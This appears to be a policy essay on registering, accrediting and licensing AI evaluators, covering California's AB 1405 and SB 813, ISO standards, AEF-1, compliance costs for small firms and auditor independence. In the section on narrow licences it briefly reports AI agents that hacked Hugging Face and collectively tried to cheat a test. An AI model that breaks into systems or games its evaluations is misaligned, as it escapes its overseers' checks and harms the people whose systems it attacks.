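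A start-up that isn't allowed to show its past work can evaluate an open model instead. It doesn't need the developer's permission to do this, and anyone can download the same model and repeat the test. It could also publish predictions that others can check later, such as a 10 per cent chance that somebody will break a particular safeguard within six months. If it makes 20 such predictions and people break ten of the safeguards, buyers will know that its tests are too easy to pass.

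## Would registration and accreditation raise quality or shut small firms out?

Registration alone will probably do little to raise quality or shut small firms out. California's new registry will list who an auditor is and how it claims to work, but the state won't test the auditor's competence. Accreditation, which is formal recognition that a firm is competent at a defined task, could keep out many of the weakest evaluators. But it costs a small firm a much larger share of its revenue than a large one, and it does little to stop a competent evaluator from being too lenient with a client.

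### What each kind of approval checks

An official body can approve a firm's entry in a register, its competence, its staff or the terms of a single job.

| Approval | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an auditor | Its identity, stated methods and acceptance of conduct rules | Whether it can do the work |
| Accrediting a firm's competence | Its procedures, equipment and skill at a defined task | Other tasks, and how well it did a particular job |
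| Certifying staff | A person's knowledge and acceptance of a professional code | Whether the employer gives them enough time and freedom |
| Setting a standard for one engagement | The evaluator's access, independence and right to publish on that job | The evaluator's skill |

A start-up could be on a register even if nobody there can get an AI agent to use hacking tools properly. An accredited laboratory might test an agent's hacking ability very well but have signed a contract that lets the developer block its report.

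### California's registry

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about who may audit AI. Neither requires developers to buy an audit. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise, and *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

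California's *AB 1405*, as enacted (CalMatters, 2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 unless they have registered. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor who checked whether OpenAI had followed its framework would have to register. A start-up that only measured how well a model breaks into networks probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't be assessing the company's controls. Red-teaming is harder to classify, because the developer may have promised the safeguards under attack in its framework. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can settle such cases by regulation.

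To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any accreditations, and a description of its services and standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to check these claims before listing the firm, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The conflict rules are more demanding. An auditor can't take on a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't by itself count as such a relationship, so developers can still choose and pay their auditors. The auditor also can't assess its own work. If Goodfire corrected faults in one of OpenAI's training runs, it couldn't conduct a covered audit of those corrections. Faculty would be a harder case, because the agency would have to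 decide whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic was likely to impair Faculty's independence.

A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, within the past 12 months, they held a job at the audited company that gave them a material role in the subject of the audit. A person who left OpenAI's monitoring team in March 2029 couldn't audit that monitoring until March 2030. They could audit Anthropic's monitoring immediately, and perhaps OpenAI's work on biological risks too. This rule is much easier for a small firm to manage than a complete ban on auditing former employers.

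The law is weaker on auditors who move to the companies they audit. CalMatters also reproduces an earlier version, which would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

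The auditor's report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them. It must also describe suitable remedies for any deficiencies and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access, which is one of the most useful requirements. If a developer showed an auditor only one stage of training, the report would have to disclose that. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. Illinois's law does require publication, though with redactions.

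Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least 10 years, so an investigator could check years later whether a tester gave up too early. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and a firm may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the state's attorney general.

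Licensed accountants have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on report contents and independence if they cover the required subject matter and follow their profession's standards. The same exemption covers the rule that an audit team must have the specialised expertise the job needs, and any further professional standards the agency adopts. Accountants' professional code requires competence, and the state's accountancy board can investigate them. Still, a start-up would have to follow new rules written for AI, while an accounting firm could rely on procedures it already has.

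### Voluntary verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status above registration. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications, the tests and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. IVO status is therefore closer to accreditation than registration is, but how close depends on criteria the agency has not yet written.

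An IVO must have enough technical experts, but they needn't be its employees, which helps small firms. The company under test may pay the IVO at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An earlier version barred any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on that company. The enacted criteria mention only operational and management dependence, and call for the IVO to ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. An evaluator that earned half its income from one developer might therefore qualify. This keeps the status open to start-ups with few customers, though these firms also have the most to lose from an unfavourable report.

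The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, and it must consider cyber security lapses among the grounds for suspension. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence.

The main reason for developers to use the system is that it might help them in court. The bill originally made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer if the auditor had reported a flaw that the developer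 then left in place.

The weaker protection gives developers less reason to buy audits, but it was probably a good change. A complete defence against lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed by the model would have borne the losses.

### The new deadlines and the November recommendations

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its IVO rules, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought these deadlines forward to 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. A Mondaq article gives both the May and December dates for the registry, but the order clearly sets it for December.

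The order doesn't change when registration becomes compulsory. If the registry opens on time, auditors will have 13 months to join before they have to. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom is due to leave office, and the next governor could change them, though the dates in the laws would still apply.

Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to go further, for example by placing IVOs inside developers' offices. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting report on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs, could revoke the licences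 of those that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider having officials assign evaluators to developers.

These are proposals, and legislators can't introduce bills to carry them out until they return on 7 December. If those bills passed, IVO status would change from an optional credential into a permit for compulsory work, and being refused it would hurt a small firm much more.

The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. A 5 per cent surcharge, for instance, would add $36,000 to a $720,000 evaluation. The surcharge might not apply to evaluators that charge nothing, such as METR, which could make it harder for start-ups to compete with non-profits.

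### Britain's professional body

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government compared certifying professionals with certifying assurance methods and accrediting the firms that use them. It preferred to start with the profession, and plans for a group of experts and industry bodies to lay its foundations with a code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance work requires. Accreditation needs agreed standards to judge firms against, and the government thought AI assurance was too new and varied to have enough of them.

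Certifying individual testers suits small firms in one respect, because the cost depends on how many people they certify. But the certificate belongs to the tester, so a start-up that pays to train someone may lose both to a developer that offers a higher salary. A professional code might also give employees some support if a manager asked them to soften a finding, although it couldn't make a developer give them access to a model.

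### ISO standards

Accreditation is already routine for laboratories that test products such as food and building materials. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must be impartial, show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty in its results and keep records that let others trace how the results were produced. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory and lists the tests it is competent to perform.

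Many accreditation requirements would improve AI evaluation. A laboratory that had to validate its scoring software might have found the fault that lowered Singapore's mathematics score in the institutes' joint exercise. But a method for drawing out a model's hacking ability may be out of date within months, whereas a laboratory can test concrete the same way for years. The accreditor would need experts who could recognise when an AI evaluation method was out of date.

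ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certifier checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and followed its own processes. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The certificate is some evidence of orderly management, but a buyer can't learn from it whether Claude can break into a network. Large audit firms already sell this kind of certification, so a government that relied on it would favour them over specialist testers.

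### AEF-1 and assurance levels

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness about its work in a single engagement. Applying the standard to each engagement suits a market in which the same organisation gets different terms from different developers, as METR did from Anthropic and OpenAI. A permanent licence for METR wouldn't show that difference. A start-up can also follow AEF-1 at little expense, because most of the work is negotiating the contract and then describing it. But a start-up with weak bargaining power may be unable to get terms that meet the standard, however good its testers are.

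*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes a good deal on trust. At the highest, the auditor checks the company continuously and could detect attempts at deception. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

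Such levels would stop a developer from presenting a two-week test as a full investigation and would help a start-up describe its work honestly. A firm of ten could offer a low-level audit of one system, but it couldn't watch a large developer all year. Buyers might, however, treat the level as a mark of the auditor's quality and ignore small firms' good work at the lower levels.

### What approval costs a small firm

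An approval would cost $200,000 a year if it required half of one employee's time (at METR's rate of about $300,000 a year per person), $30,000 for outside assessors and $20,000 for secure record-keeping. The table compares two firms that each earn $300,000 per employee.

| | 10-person firm | 1,000-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $3 million | $300 million |
| One approval at $200,000 | 6.7% of revenue | 0.07% of revenue |
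| Four separate approvals | 26.7% | 0.27% |
| One approval that three other places accept for $20,000 each | 8.7% | 0.09% |

The large firm would probably pay more than $200,000, because it has more staff and records to check. But even if it paid $1 million, the cost would be 0.33 per cent of its revenue, a twentieth of the small firm's share. If the small firm made a 10 per cent profit, a single approval would take two-thirds of it. To recover the cost from customers, it would have to add about $48,000 to the price of each $720,000 evaluation.

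The rules might drive such a firm out of auditing without closing it, in which case California would lose a specialist auditor. If covered audits brought in only a quarter of the firm's revenue, or $750,000, the approval would cost more than a quarter of that income. The firm might reasonably stop offering audits and go back to private red-teaming, for which AB 1405 probably requires no registration.

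Registration under AB 1405 should cost much less than $200,000, since the agency can't charge more in fees than it reasonably spends running the scheme. But each auditor's fee would depend on how many register. If the registry cost the state $1 million a year, 200 auditors could cover it with $5,000 each, while 20 would have to pay $50,000 each. Basing fees on revenue would protect the smallest firms.

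### Would entry rules stop rubber-stamping?

An entry test that shallow evaluators fail would let buyers distinguish careful evaluators from shallow ones. Careful firms, including small ones with no reputation, could then charge a fair price. This may be one reason some auditors welcome regulation. BABL AI, a commercial AI auditor, announced on its website that it supported an early version of California's AB 1405 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). But an established auditor also gains if the rules keep out new competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the rules would improve quality.

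The threat of losing a licence also gives evaluators a reason to be honest, and it has the most effect on small firms with few clients. In the earlier comparison, honesty became more profitable than dishonesty for the firm with two equal clients only when the chance of exposure reached 30 per cent. If that firm needed a licence for all its work and exposure led the state to revoke it, the firm would lose both clients instead of one, and the threshold would fall to 15 per cent. For the firm with forty equal clients, the threshold would hardly change.

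But the threat of losing accreditation works only if somebody catches false reports. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors and could strike them off, yet many filed false reports. Their reports became more accurate when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them, even though the entry rules stayed much the same.

California's laws leave the same gap because the developer still chooses the auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators admit to being careful because they want developers to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" at a state Senate hearing, according to CalMatters. Having officials assign the evaluators would reduce this pressure more than requiring applicants to provide more information.

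### The risk of acting too early

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature, objecting to compulsory audits before comprehensive standards and qualified auditors existed, according to a 2025 analysis from the California Legislature. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, also opposes compulsory AI audits. It argues that without common standards, auditors will measure systems against different benchmarks and the quality of their work will vary.

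These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but they are right about the standards. Even government institutes got different results from the same test of the same model. Their objection is stronger against the compulsory testing in the November recommendations than against the laws as Newsom signed them, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

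Waiting has drawbacks too, since companies already sell evaluations and buyers rely on them. Governments can require auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest, keep their records and report what they couldn't examine, even if nobody has agreed on a benchmark or knows the best way to test a model.

Technical rules are more likely to lock in a bad method. Suppose a regulator had approved a cyber test with the lower of the two token limits that UK AISI compared. That limit made the best models look much weaker than they were, so accredited laboratories would have kept underestimating them while a start-up with a better method waited for approval. Requiring evaluators to show that raising the token limit no longer raises the score would stay useful longer than any fixed limit.

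SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, which should help. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from tests their models can pass. An earlier version of the bill would have given more of this work to a dedicated state commission. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the commission would have written both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced safety standards. The enacted law dropped the commission, so a general government agency will need to find the expertise.

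Legal requirements can also lower evaluators' ambitions. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan argued that strong requirements can prevent testing done just for show. Both could be right, depending on the requirement. An auditor could meet a requirement to have a written procedure without testing well, but not a requirement to find planted flaws.

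If Europe set a standard so strict that only two firms could meet it, and both were busy, developers might use the exception in the EU's code of practice to go without outside testing.

### Narrow licences

Governments could license firms for particular tests, as accreditation bodies do with laboratories. A ten-person start-up could then prove its skill at cyber evaluation without hiring biologists. Under AB 1405, the expertise an audit team needs already depends on the particular job, and the agency could apply the same idea when it writes the criteria for IVOs. The licence should cover a purpose, such as measuring whether a model can attack networks unaided, so that the firm can improve its method without reapplying.

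The drawback of licensing firms by type of risk is that a dangerous model may not fit a single category. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined hacking with collective attempts to cheat a test. A cyber specialist might have studied the break-in and an alignment specialist might have studied the cheating, without either seeing how the two were connected. If several licensed firms each examine one risk, somebody has to be responsible for combining their findings.

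### Shared secure facilities

Small firms could also share the cost of protecting developers' secrets. Two full-time security specialists would cost $600,000 a year at METR's rate, a fifth of the ten-person firm's revenue in the example above. If ten such firms shared a secure testing site with the same two specialists, each would pay $60,000 for them, or 2 per cent of its revenue. A government could let evaluators rent such a site by the week and accept the site's security checks as part of their applications.

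A shared site would be a more attractive target, because a single break-in might expose the work of all ten firms. The operator would have to keep each firm's files separate. A developer shouldn't run the site, because it could learn how its evaluators planned to test its AI.

### Mutual recognition

An evaluator that works in several places may soon need several approvals. Illinois sets its own qualifications for auditors, and the EU code sets others for evaluators. The federal FRONTIER Act would create its own license for IVOs and override state rules, so the status a start-up spent 2027 earning in California might no longer count.

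If governments accepted one another's approvals, the ten-person firm in the table would spend 8.7 per cent of its revenue on four approvals instead of 26.7 per cent. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's laboratories under international agreements. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by telling the agency to accept, as far as practicable, existing audits that meet its requirements. Mondaq warns that acceptance isn't automatic and that companies would first have to work out what their earlier audits didn't cover. The provision applies only to audit reports, so it doesn't give an auditor approved elsewhere the right to work in California.

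Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but O'Shaughnessy thought an international system would be very hard to create until the United States had a national one. Countries that recognize each other's approvals also need a shared minimum standard, because otherwise evaluators will apply wherever approval is easiest and the weakest regulator will in effect set the rules for everyone.

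### Working under a larger firm

A start-up can avoid much of the expense by working for a larger firm that already has the approval. SB 813 allows this, since an IVO can engage outside experts. AB 1405 is less clear. It bans unregistered firms from conducting a covered audit but doesn't specify whether a specialist that runs one test within a larger audit counts as conducting it. The agency could exempt such specialists from registration as long as the main auditor takes responsibility for their work and checks them for conflicts of interest.

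The specialist would then depend on the larger firm for its next job. If an accounting firm earned far more from a developer's other business than from the audit, it might leave out an awkward result or hire a more agreeable specialist the following year. The specialist could ask for its findings to appear in full in the final report, under its own name. That would also give a new firm a public record to cite when applying for its own licence.
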